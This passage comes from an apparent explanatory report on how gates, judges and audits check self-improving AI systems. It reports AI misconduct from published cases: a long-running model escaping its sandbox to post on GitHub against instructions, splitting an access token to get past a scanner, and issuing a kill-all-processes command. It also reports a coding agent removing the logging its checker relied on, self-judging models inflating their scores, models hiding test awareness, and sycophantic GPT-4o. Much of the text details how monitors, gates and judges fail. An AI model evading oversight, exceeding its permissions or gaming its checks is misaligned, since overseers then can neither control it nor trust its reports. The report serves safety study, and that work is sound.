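The machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove. Moser and colleagues show that, with their simple score, some improvements will always be lost this way. To prove that a candidate improves on a bad program, the machine has to prove that the old program will never print 1, however long it runs. For some programs this is true but can't be proved from the machine's axioms, so with any fixed set of sound axioms the machine misses infinitely many improvements. In reply to a similar objection, Schmidhuber argues that a real machine has a limited life and faces a limited number of events, so theorems about infinitely many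 cases matter less.

To prove that version 31 of its model writes better programs than version 30, a company would need axioms about what customers will ask for and what they will consider good. If these axioms were wrong, a valid proof could still lead the company to approve a worse model.

Another difficulty, called the Löbian obstacle, arises when a system that acts on proofs is to hand over to a successor that does the same. Ideally, the system would first prove that everything its successor proves is true, but by Löb's theorem a consistent system cannot prove this in general even about its own proofs. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes one way around this, which is to let the successor prove theorems but not act on them. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport say in *Understanding Trust* (2025) that the obstacle also doesn't apply to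 systems that reason with probabilities. They prove that, under strong assumptions, certain systems of this kind would not expect to gain from modifying themselves, but they describe the results as sketches and consider them far from practical advice.

Proofs are easier to use as a gate when the claim is narrow. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a design in which a language model can propose a change to a running program along with a proof, which a small, trusted checker verifies. In one example, the program is an interpreter, which runs code written in a programming language. The checker accepts a change that makes the expression (2 3 4) mean 2 × 3 × 4, because the proof shows that existing expressions such as (+ 1 2) keep their values. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result. The gate guarantees that existing behavior is preserved,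 which is much easier to define than improvement, but someone still has to judge whether the new feature is useful.

### Total risk and total progress

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can go on accepting safe changes for ever while keeping the total risk limited. Let δ(*n*) be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe candidate in round *n*, and let *t*(*n*) be the chance that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens requires that

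δ(1) + δ(2) + δ(3) + … is finite, and

*t*(1) + *t*(2) + *t*(3) + … is infinite.

If the first condition holds, there is some chance that the gate will never accept an unsafe candidate. A gate with a constant 1% error rate fails this condition because its total risk grows without limit. The Statistical Gödel Machine's error budget of 5% for the whole run satisfies it. The second condition excludes gates that in effect stop accepting anything.

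Scrivens considers gates that classify a candidate as safe or unsafe from some measured features. If unsafe candidates can also have the features that safe ones have, the two chances are linked by the inequality

*t*(*n*) ≤ C × δ(*n*)^β,

where β is between 0 and 1, and C is larger when the two groups are easier to tell apart. Suppose that the gate gives every candidate a score, that the scores of safe and of unsafe candidates each follow a bell curve, and that the safe ones average one standard deviation higher. The inequality then holds with β = 2/3 and C ≈ 2.7. If the gate may accept one unsafe candidate in 1,000, it can accept at most 2.7% of safe ones. If it may accept only one in a million, the limit is 0.027%.

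The total of *t*(*n*) is therefore finite whenever δ(*n*) falls at least as fast as 1/*n*ᵖ for some *p* above 1. In the bell-curve example, the best classifier that followed the run-wide error budget would accept only about 0.6 safe candidates on average, however long it ran and even if every candidate were safe. But Scrivens acknowledges an exception to the theorem. If the risk falls more slowly, for instance in proportion to 1/(*n* (ln *n*)²), the total risk is still finite, and the best classifier may satisfy both conditions. So the theorem doesn't show that classifiers always fail, and the more useful result is a limit for a fixed number of rounds.

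For a million rounds, Scrivens allows a total risk of 1, which means one false acceptance on average if every candidate is unsafe. Spreading this risk evenly works best, at one in a million per round. The gate must set its threshold about 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe score, which is 3.75 above the average safe score. Only about 87 in a million safe candidates score that high, so the gate accepts at most about 87 of them in the whole run. Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 for a verifier, a gate that accepts only candidates it can show to be safe.

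These are often described as improvements, but the calculation counts safe changes, whether or not they make the system any better.

### How much do safe and unsafe candidates overlap?

The figure of 87 depends heavily on how well the gate can tell the two groups apart. Independent test results add up, so if one result separates the groups by one standard deviation, nine such results separate them by three and 25 by five. The same formula then gives these limits on the number of safe candidates that the best classifier accepts:

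| Separation, in standard deviations | 50 rounds, total risk 0.05 | 1 million rounds, total risk 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 87 |
| 3 | 23 | about 40,000 |
| 5 | 49 | about 600,000 |

With 25 times as much evidence about each candidate, the classifier overtakes the verifier. A company that can test thoroughly should therefore care less about whether its gate counts as a classifier than about how informative its tests are. More tests won't help if they all miss the same fault, because their results are then not independent.

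In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested 18 classifiers on a small neural network that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. The candidates were copies of the network with random changes to its 240 weights, and most classifiers used the weights or summaries of them to identify unsafe copies. All 18 failed the two conditions. One deep network classified its 1,000 training examples perfectly, but on new candidates its totals were 52 for δ and 66 for *t*, so it could barely distinguish safe copies from unsafe ones.

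This is weak evidence about the gates that AI developers would use. Hardly anyone would judge a coding model by its raw weights when they could run it. In the same experiments, two gates that simulated each candidate's behaviour in full accepted some safe candidates and no unsafe ones, but they needed much more computation. Any classifier with a constant error rate fails the first condition by definition, so we can learn little from the 18 failures about how well a classifier could do with better information or a stricter threshold.

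### What the verifier verifies

Scrivens's verifier starts from a version that is known to be safe and draws a ball around its weights. In the robot example, the starting network always stays at least 0.326 units away from the obstacles. This is its safety margin, *m*. The second number, *L*, limits how far the robot's path can shift when the weights change. With *L* = 44.57, moving the weights by a distance *s* shifts the path by at most 44.57*s*. The radius of the ball is therefore

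*r* = *m*/*L* = 0.326/44.57 ≈ 0.0073.

If *L* is correct, any network within this distance of the starting one will avoid the obstacles. Checking a candidate means calculating one distance, which takes about 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for a full simulation.

The figure of 500,000 assumes that half of all safe candidates fall inside the ball, which is realistic only if the proposed changes are tiny. The classifiers were given random changes about 30 times as large as the changes for which this assumption holds. At that size, the verifier would accept fewer than one candidate in a million, and so fewer than one in the whole run. Even if it did accept 500,000 candidates, they would all lie within 0.0073 of the starting weights. When Scrivens searched for the best network inside a ball of this kind, performance rose by only about 3%.

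To go further, the system has to move to a new version, verify it from scratch and draw another ball around it. This has the same form as the induction argument for step audits, with a fixed safety condition that every new centre must satisfy. Moving through ten balls in a row improved the robot's performance by about 10%. But the margin usually shrinks if better performance brings the system closer to unsafe behaviour. In a typical run with a simulated robot arm that had to avoid obstacles, the margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001 over ten balls, which left almost no room for further changes. In one of five such runs, the verifier also accepted six unsafe versions, which should be impossible if *L* is correct. For an arm without obstacles, the margin roughly doubled, but in that case "safe" meant only that the reward stayed above a minimum, and the optimisation was raising the reward anyway.

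Defining "safe" is an even bigger problem for language models. In a test on GPT-2, a version counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the value it had after fine-tuning. A coding model could meet that requirement and still hide error messages.

Scrivens also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for 200 updates and defined safety by its answers to ten hostile prompts. The verifier accepted 158 updates without running the prompts, and the model passed the full check after each of the other 42. With 50 prompts instead of ten, the distance calculation changed very little and the verifier accepted nearly as many updates, but the model failed 20 of the 49 full checks and did not meet the safety standard at the end.

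For models of this size, *L* is also only an estimate, based on sample changes and multiplied by five for caution. Scrivens derives a formula that would give a proven value, but computing a useful one remains an open problem. The formula would give a model like this a ball with room for only about two ordinary fine-tuning updates, too few to be of much use to a company with 50 full rounds of training.

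### Worst cases and ordinary loops

Moser and colleagues' first theorem shows that every fully automatic gate has at least one candidate that defeats it, but they don't claim that any existing system is broken. The theorem doesn't show how often such candidates occur. The defeating candidate contains a copy of the gate and does the opposite of what the gate predicts, which an ordinary bug fix doesn't do. The theorem rules out a guarantee that the gate will be right about every possible program, but a company can do without that guarantee if its gate is right about nearly all the candidates it actually receives.

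The worst case matters more if the model that proposes candidates learns to predict what the gate will accept. It could learn this by questioning the reviewer, reading the reviewer's comments, or observing which earlier candidates passed. If version 30 proposes version 31 and another language model reviews it, all three may be possible. The company can block questions and withhold comments, but a loop that builds on accepted changes always reveals something about what the gate accepts.

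The first theorem covers only programs that always finish, so it doesn't apply to a gate that consults people. People may still judge wrongly, but they can ask for another test or notice that the agent has stopped attempting long repairs. If they approve whatever has the higher score, the gate fails in the same cases as an automatic one. Scrivens's inequality does apply to people, because it covers any rule for accepting or rejecting candidates on overlapping evidence. Reviewers who see only the features that a classifier uses therefore can't do better than the best classifier.

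## Losses that a check of one step does not show

A candidate can do as well as its predecessor on every test and still be a worse basis for later rounds. It may have lost a backup safeguard or carry a trait that the tests do not bring out. The judge that compares the two versions may have changed, or the model may have recognised the test.

### Safeguards that cover for one another

So, Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, studied the loss of backup safeguards in agents that edit their own harness. In one of their two test environments, AppWorld, an agent runs errands for a user in simulated versions of apps such as Gmail and Amazon. Its notes contain login details, and in some tasks the note for the app it needs holds another person's working password. The harness started with four safeguards:

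- *Owner labels:* every note begins with the name of the person it belongs to.
- *Credential check:* the agent looks up its user's own login details and uses a password from the notes only if it matches.
- *Account check:* after logging in, the agent confirms that the account is its user's.
- *General warning:* the agent must never act on another person's account.

The researchers measured misuse with all 16 combinations of these safeguards. They counted a harness as protected if the agent misused a password in at most 5% of the tasks with such a trap. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the model, either the owner labels or the credential check alone was enough. The account check and the general warning only reduced misuse.

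The margin of a protected harness is the smallest number of safeguards whose removal leaves it unprotected. With all four safeguards, the margin is 2, because the harness stays protected until both the labels and the credential check are gone. Deleting the account check and the warning doesn't change the margin, but deleting the credential check as well reduces it to 1. The agent still rarely misuses a password, but now only the labels prevent it.

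A deletion is "masked" if the harness is protected both before and after it. Masked deletions are hard to notice because the remaining safeguards still work. By definition, the new harness causes harm in at most 5% of trap tasks, so a gate that runs four of them will detect new harm at most 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% of the time. In AppWorld, masked deletions caused new harm in 1.6% of trap tasks, compared with 42% for deletions that left the agent unprotected. At the 1.6% rate, a four-task gate would detect new harm about 6% of the time.

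### How the gates responded

In one study, So and colleagues ran 411 improvement loops under ten acceptance rules, or gates. In 393 of them, each round included a proposal to delete a randomly chosen remaining safeguard, which the gate accepted or rejected. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the harness freely. Loops normally lasted eight rounds. Each decision used 40 tasks, about four of which contained a trap. Because the deletions were planted, they show how a gate responds but not how often a real system would propose one.

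In AppWorld, a greedy gate accepted 48% of the deletions. It left the harness unprotected in 5 of 6 loops, with no safeguards remaining in 4 of them. A rule like the one in *Self-Harness*, which requires a gain on one half of the tasks and no loss on the other, left it unprotected in 2 of 6. A paired test, which accepts a candidate only if it wins clearly more tasks than it loses, accepted 4% of the deletions and kept the harness protected in all 6 loops.

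These three gates accepted 32 deletions that left the harness protected. In the 114 trap tasks that came with those deletions, the new version never caused harm that the old one had avoided, so the test results showed no sign of a problem.

Deleting a safeguard made almost no difference to task success in AppWorld, so the greedy gate accepted or rejected such deletions mostly by chance. The paired test avoided this by accepting very few changes of any kind. It would accept a change with a real gain of 7.5 points only 8% of the time, compared with 96% for the greedy gate. Even so, if the measured acceptance rates continued for 64 rounds, the harness would have a 19% chance of ending up unprotected.

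### Why more test tasks can remove more safeguards

The paired test gives much less protection when safeguards reduce performance on ordinary tasks. In the second environment, OpsSim, an agent clears out-of-date entries from a simulated computer service, and some notes suggest a shortcut that would also delete entries still in use. With a limit of three steps per task, following the safeguards often left too few steps for the work. DeepSeek solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Deleting the safeguards therefore brought a real gain, and the paired test left 7 of 12 harnesses unprotected, compared with 11 of 12 for the greedy gate.

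A larger batch of test tasks makes the paired test more likely to detect the gain from deleting a safeguard. Suppose that a deletion lets the agent solve one more task in ten and never makes it fail one. At the 5% level, the test accepts the deletion once the agent has solved five more tasks without the safeguard, because five wins and no losses would occur by chance only 1 time in 32. The probability of acceptance is about 4% with 20 tasks, 37% with 40 and 99% with 120. With 120 tasks, the test also begins to detect the smaller gains from deleting safeguards that hinder the agent less.

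So and colleagues confirmed this by varying how much one safeguard, an instruction to ask an entry's owner before deleting it, lowered task success. When it lowered success by 15 points, all six harnesses kept their protection with 20 tasks per decision and lost it with 40. When it lowered success by only 3 points, none lost protection with 40 tasks, but five of six did with 120. The 120 tasks came from a pool of 60, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

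The usual advice is to test more, and extra tasks do help a gate detect real gains in whatever the score measures. But if a safeguard only lowers the score, extra tasks also make the gate more likely to approve removing it.

### A harness that was safe with only one model

A gate can also look for harm directly. The table shows the results of six AppWorld loops for each gate. The last column gives the rate of misuse when a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, used the final harness:

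| Gate | Left unprotected | Average final margin | Misuse with Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Greedy, but rejects new harm in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Greedy, plus 120 harm tests of each version | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Greedy, plus harm tests with each safeguard removed in turn | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Paired test | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

The 120 harm tests kept every harness protected but still allowed most of the backup safeguards to be deleted. The tests worked much better in a version of OpsSim where each trap had exactly one safeguard and no backups. There, they rejected all 23 deletions that the greedy gate had accepted.

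In one AppWorld loop, a gate checked each change and rejected it if it caused new harm in the batch. The gate detected no such harm from three deletions and accepted them, and the margin fell from 2 to 1. The final harness misused passwords in 2.5% of runs with DeepSeek, which still counts as protected, but in 57.5% with Qwen3-30B.

Qwen3-30B, the weaker model, relied mainly on the owner labels. It misused passwords in 2 of 200 runs when a harness kept the labels and at least one other safeguard, in 9 of 40 with the labels alone, and in 89 of 200 without the labels. The credential check was a good substitute for the labels with DeepSeek, so tests with that model could not show that another model would need them.

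A company could have this problem if it developed a harness with its best model and then reused it with a cheaper one without retesting it. The effect would probably be smaller in practice, because few companies would choose Qwen3-30B for this work when it solved only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks. With two more capable models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, the final harnesses from the other gates led to misuse only about 2.5 percentage points more often than those from the paired test.

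### Protecting the backups

The simplest remedy is to put the safety rules where the loop cannot edit them. In four of the free-rewriting loops, So and colleagues restored the safety text after every edit. All four resulting harnesses kept their safeguards and did better on ordinary tasks than the harnesses produced with any other gate in the free-rewriting loops. With Qwen3-30B, the four harnesses misused passwords in 1.9% of runs. But one of them had gained a tip, outside the safety text, that advised against extra account checks.

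Someone also has to decide which text matters for safety. When So and colleagues ran GEPA, an existing tool for optimising prompts, three times, all three final harnesses kept the password rules word for word and caused no harm with DeepSeek. But in two of them, GEPA had turned the notes template into an instruction to log in with the stored details. With Qwen3-30B, these two harnesses misused passwords in 2 of 40 and 5 of 40 runs, compared with none of 80 for the original harness. A reviewer who checked only that the rules were still there would have approved both.

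Another remedy is to test each candidate with one safeguard removed at a time and accept it only if it stays protected every time. This amounts to requiring a margin of at least 2. With four safeguards and 30 trap tasks for each, this test takes 120 extra runs per candidate. Thirty runs are too few to measure a 5% rate accurately, which may be why the average final margin in AppWorld was only 1.33.

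This gate also kept every harness protected in the three-step version of OpsSim, but it lowered ordinary task success by 35 points. Freezing only the one safeguard DeepSeek needed lowered it by 5 points. The gate also did not detect changes of wording, and it let through a weaker credential check in all three of its free-rewriting loops.

Reading the changes can reveal losses that tests miss. A reviewer of round 31 can see that it deleted a rule even if no test result changed, and comparing the current harness with version 0's gives a list of every rule removed since. Nobody has such a list for safeguards trained into a model's weights, so their margin is much harder to measure.

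### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can pass a trait to another model through training data that has no visible connection to that trait. Researchers call this subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated it with lists of numbers, code and written reasoning. In their experiments, it worked only if both models came from the same original model or behaved very similarly. Every version in the company's project descends from version 0, so this condition would probably hold.

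In their owl experiment, Vo and colleagues tested whether such a trait survives a series of steps. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples in which the answer named an owl. They then had this model continue 30,000 number sequences and kept only the continuations made up of digits and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on those and used it to generate the numbers for the next generation. They repeated this for ten generations in each of three lineages.

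To measure the trait, they asked each model 20 questions that called for a choice of animal, three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned owls. The original model never mentioned one in 300 answers. Across the three lineages, the share fell from 100% in the first models to 55.6% after one generation and 21.1% after ten. An auditor who compared each generation with the one before would therefore usually have seen a slight improvement. Only a comparison with the original model would have shown that the preference should not have been there.

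Vo and colleagues also measured the trait in the models' activations. For each lineage, they calculated the average direction in which owl training had shifted the activations of the first models in the other two lineages. They then measured how far each later model's activations had shifted in that direction. After ten generations, the shift was still about 57% as large as in the first models, although the models mentioned owls only about a fifth as often.

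All the training had used Qwen's default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. When the researchers used an empty system prompt instead, the two measures gave opposite results for the tenth generation. None of its 180 answers mentioned owls, but the internal measure was positive for every question in all three lineages. The first models still mentioned owls in 75% to 87% of answers, so the questions could bring out the trait. A control chain that began without any owl training scored essentially zero on the internal measure.

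To test whether this hidden difference could affect behaviour, the researchers added the tenth generation's shift in activations to the original model. With the empty system prompt, the model then mentioned owls in 19% of its answers. Shifts taken from the control models never had this effect.

If a company tested such a model with an empty system prompt and released it with the default one, it would find nothing in its tests, but the model would mention owls in response to about a fifth of customers' questions about animals. The reverse could also happen, so it is worth testing every version under several system prompts.

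The experiment covers one harmless preference in one small model, trained through a small add-on to its weights. Other researchers found that subliminal learning disappears when training changes all the weights. Vo and colleagues hand-picked two of the three lineages, so the rate of decay may not be typical. Their internal measure also required models known to have the trait. Without those, an auditor would need an open-ended search such as a crosscoder, and a preference learned from numbers was the hardest case for *Delta-Crosscoder*.

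Faults in a harness can persist in the same way, but they are easier to read. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on an agent that could rewrite its instructions and its method of improvement. Some of its practice tasks involved websites with untrusted security certificates, and the agent added an instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on clean practice tasks. *What Survives Self-Evolution* (2026) reports that a planted component lasted between 8 and 21 generations in two other self-improving coding agents. A check for new faults in each round would find such a fault only in the round where it first appeared.

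### Judges that change in the same loop

When no program can check an answer, a self-improvement loop often uses a language model as the judge, and some loops train the judge too. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes two such designs. In self-rewarding training, one model writes several answers, grades them and learns from the best and the worst. Meta-rewarding also grades the grades, so that the model learns to judge as well as to answer. In both designs, the grading standard can change in every round because the model that grades is also being trained.

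Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, call this criterion drift and point out that scores from different rounds are no longer on the same scale. Having the new judge rescore version 30, as after any change of judge, corrects for this if the judge has become more generous, but not if it has learned to prefer the kind of answer the loop now produces.

In Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on its verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, with everything else the same, this inflation disappeared and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

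Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning in writing. This left more room for the judge to overstate accuracy, which it can do only by accepting wrong answers. It can add up to 80 points if 20% of answers are correct, but at most 10 if 90% are correct. When the models reasoned normally and solved most of the problems, the gap was roughly 9 to 13 points.

The same thing can happen with code. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), a small coding model repeatedly trained on 5,000 of its own programs, chosen by different kinds of reviewer. When the model reviewed its own programs, its verdicts could become more favourable while the code got worse. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, this self-review eventually has no more effect than no review. An agent's reports on its own changes can be just as uninformative. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake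 Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), the agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, so a gate that relied on its reports would have accepted every change.

Training a judge inside the loop does not necessarily make it worse. The judge in *J-Zero* (2026) improved from 92.61% to 93.95% on a fixed benchmark while it trained alongside the model it graded. In *JET* (2026), revising the judge reduced its average error on new cases by 21%, but the original judge was more accurate on complete failures, which an overseer may care about most.

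### What a fixed judge does and does not solve

A judge that the loop cannot alter holds every version to the same standard, but the loop can still learn to satisfy it without doing better work. Zhou kept a copy of the original judge fixed and gave it the wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. Training had made the errors more convincing, so part of the inflation would have happened even with a fixed judge.

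Using several judges did not solve this. Models from two other families, Llama and Gemma, also accepted more of the wrong answers after the training. A panel that accepted an answer only if all three families agreed still passed 55% of the wrong ones, up from 44%.

Chen and colleagues give a formula for what this does to an audit. On average,

audited gain − true gain = λ × (increase in bias).

Here the bias is the amount by which the loop's judge overrates a version, and λ is how much of that bias the auditor's judge shares. If the bias has grown by 10 points since version 0 and λ is 0.5, the audit overstates the gain by 5 points. Zhou's results suggest that choosing a judge from another company does not guarantee a λ close to zero.

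A fixed judge also passes on its blind spots. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) trained two models to answer questions or admit they did not know. With a Qwen model as judge, at one setting of its strictness, they learned to refuse 82% and 98% of the questions they could previously answer about the capitals of former countries. When each model instead treated its most common answer as correct, provided enough of its attempts agreed, the figures were 9% and 11%.

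A judge that never changes can still become less reliable if the cases it judges change. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this judge drift and treats it as something to correct regularly during use. Drift is not inevitable, though. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) set up a judge using answers from four other models, froze it and used it to train Qwen3-1.7B. Over 25,600 answers, the judge's stated probability that an answer was correct differed from the actual rate by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for a more ordinary judge.

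Giving the judge some independent access to the truth helps more. Zhou found that a judge told to work out the problem again still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging, it accepted only 1.2%. This requires problems that the judge can solve, so it would be less useful for a judge much weaker than the system it oversees.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets judges change only at certain times. One judge stays fixed for a series of rounds while possible replacements compete on a separate set of cases with known answers. Its coding agent passed 82.1% of fresh tasks, compared with 75.0% for an earlier method. *VeriFine* (2026) also keeps a fixed judge, based on human annotations, alongside one that changes. If the changing judge's rewards rise but the fixed judge's scores do not, the system revises the changing judge.

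A company can also keep a fixed set of answers and have every new judge grade them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring drift as 1 minus the correlation between the new and original grades, but nobody has validated this measure. It would miss a judge that had become uniformly more lenient. If the new judge added 10 points to every grade, the correlation would still be 1 and the measured drift would be 0, so the company should also compare the average grades.

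The way people judge answers also changes over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tracked people's votes on 18 unchanged models. The share of comparisons in which people rated both answers as bad rose by an average of 1.4 percentage points a month, so someone who followed one model would have concluded that it was getting worse. Subtracting the change seen in other unchanged models reduced the trend to 0.19 points. If people help decide which versions to accept, the company can include some old answers in every round and correct for changes in how people rate them.

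A loop may also disable its judge instead of passing its checks. So and colleagues mention that the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself, removed the logging that its detector of invented facts relied on. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) restricts what the agent can edit so that it cannot switch off the verifier or replace the model. This risk is perhaps the strongest reason to keep the judge outside the loop, because it applies no matter how accurate the judge is.

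### When a model suspects a test

All these comparisons assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found that, in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests, the model considered that it might be in a test but did not mention this in its output. The model may not have behaved differently as a result, but the finding makes good behaviour in those tests weaker evidence about ordinary use. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute, draws on expert interviews to examine the wider problem of how AI systems may become harder to audit.

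A model could also reason about its training. If it believes one answer is right but expects training to reward another, it might give the rewarded answer so that training leaves its views unchanged. A model that did this regularly would make a step hard to audit, because its answers during training would not show what it had learned.

Comparing two versions on the same test cancels the effect of test awareness only if both suspect the test equally often. As a simple model, suppose that a version always behaves well when it suspects a test and otherwise behaves as it would in use. If misconduct in use rises from 2% to 4% and both versions suspect half of the tests, the measured rates are 1% and 2%. The doubling is still visible, but detecting it takes about twice as many tests than if neither suspected any, and about ten times as many if both suspect 90% of them.

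The comparison fails if awareness of being tested grows between versions. For example, version 30 might misbehave in 2% of the tests it does not detect and the candidate in 4%, while neither misbehaves in the tests it detects. If version 30 detects 20% of the tests and the candidate detects 60%, the measured rates are 0.8 × 2% = 1.6% and 0.4 × 4% = 1.6%. The auditor sees no change even though the underlying rate of misconduct has doubled. If awareness rises further, the candidate will look safer than its predecessor. Comparing it with version 0 could be even more misleading, because awareness has had more rounds to grow.

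An auditor should therefore measure every version's awareness of being tested, but counting how often a model mentions a test is not enough. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning (chains of thought) to the process that assigned rewards. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. If rewards depend on the reasoning, a model can learn to leave out whatever lowers them, so a model that mentions tests less often may still suspect them as often as before.

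Internal measurements could show whether suspicion remains. An auditor could also suppress the features linked to suspicion in both version 30 and the candidate, then repeat the tests. If misconduct then rose more in the candidate, the original comparison probably missed part of the change. Suppressing features can affect a model in other ways, so the auditor would also need to suppress some unrelated features as a control.

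## What AI developers check, and when

OpenAI and Anthropic compare new models with old ones, but their published procedures do not call for an audit after every round of improvement. They usually run checks before starting a large training run, before giving staff or the public a new model, after changing a model already in use, or after a set number of months. A model can go through many rounds of improvement between checks.

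OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages, which are research, use by staff and public release. A Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to each new stage, and that the review assesses the safeguards as well as the model.

These reviews are acceptance gates, but they apply to moving a model to a new setting, and its weights may stay the same. A version that is safe enough on isolated computers may not be safe enough on a company's own network, so the condition a model has to meet changes from one gate to the next.

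### During training

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can prevent harm yet. In 2026 it also began to ask for more evidence about a model before training continues. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next while it strengthened its isolation and monitoring. The company also held back its largest planned training run while it did smaller ones, partly to gather more evidence that its models were aligned.

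In the terms used here, OpenAI postponed a step because it knew too little about what the step would do. But smaller runs are useful evidence only if the large run changes the model in a similar way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as one limitation of its assessment, that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence about the risks, of the kind the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI still called the full standard an aspiration at the time, because new and complex behaviour can emerge at each level of ability, but it had introduced safety cases by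 November.

This is a change from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which applied most of its requirements at release. That framework required safeguards during development if a model reached the highest ("Critical") level of dangerous ability, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it.

A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October 2026, had a different cause. A model in training had found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until it had investigated and blocked the route in two independent ways. In this case OpenAI lacked evidence about the isolation, which comparing the model with its predecessor would not have provided.

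### Before staff use a model

OpenAI tests a model for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, before staff can use it for ordinary work. Once they can, the model can reach the internet, OpenAI's source code and its internal messages. OpenAI also recreates past sessions of its coding assistant, Codex, and measures how the new model tends to behave in them. Running an older model on the same sessions would allow a direct comparison of the two models on realistic work.

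Anthropic also has a review before internal use. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026, Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of an unreleased model, called Model 2, to write software and generate training data. If rare misalignment can compound from one model to its successors, as Anthropic has warned, a model used this way can pass it on before release, and a check at public release would come too late.

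### The long-running model of July 2026

Tests before internal use can also miss a failure completely. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work by itself for very long periods. During limited, monitored use by staff, it misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had not covered.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post results only on OpenAI's internal Slack, but the contest's rules asked for public submissions on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, then found one and posted its result on GitHub.

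In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the attempt because the model's code contained an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces that were joined only when the program ran. It openly wrote that it did this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI's existing controls mostly judged single actions, and each of the model's actions could look acceptable even when the combined result was not. Drift between versions can add up in the same way. The earlier models' better record was also weak evidence about this model, since they may have stayed inside the sandbox only because they gave up sooner.

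OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can interrupt it. It then recreated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out.

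Staff then regained limited access, and OpenAI saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks. The replays are better evidence that OpenAI had dealt with the known failures than that no others remained. Withdrawing the model also could not undo everything it had done. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six successive record entries cited it.

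### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Before a public release, OpenAI runs further safety tests and automated attacks, and outsiders test its most capable models. OpenAI also reviews the alerts from staff use to see whether the model's behaviour has changed. Updates to a public model are closer to the steps of the 50-round example, and one such update is the best-documented case of a bad step passing its checks.

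On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Two days later, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have caused the sycophancy together. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believed the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal,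 which had been limiting sycophancy.

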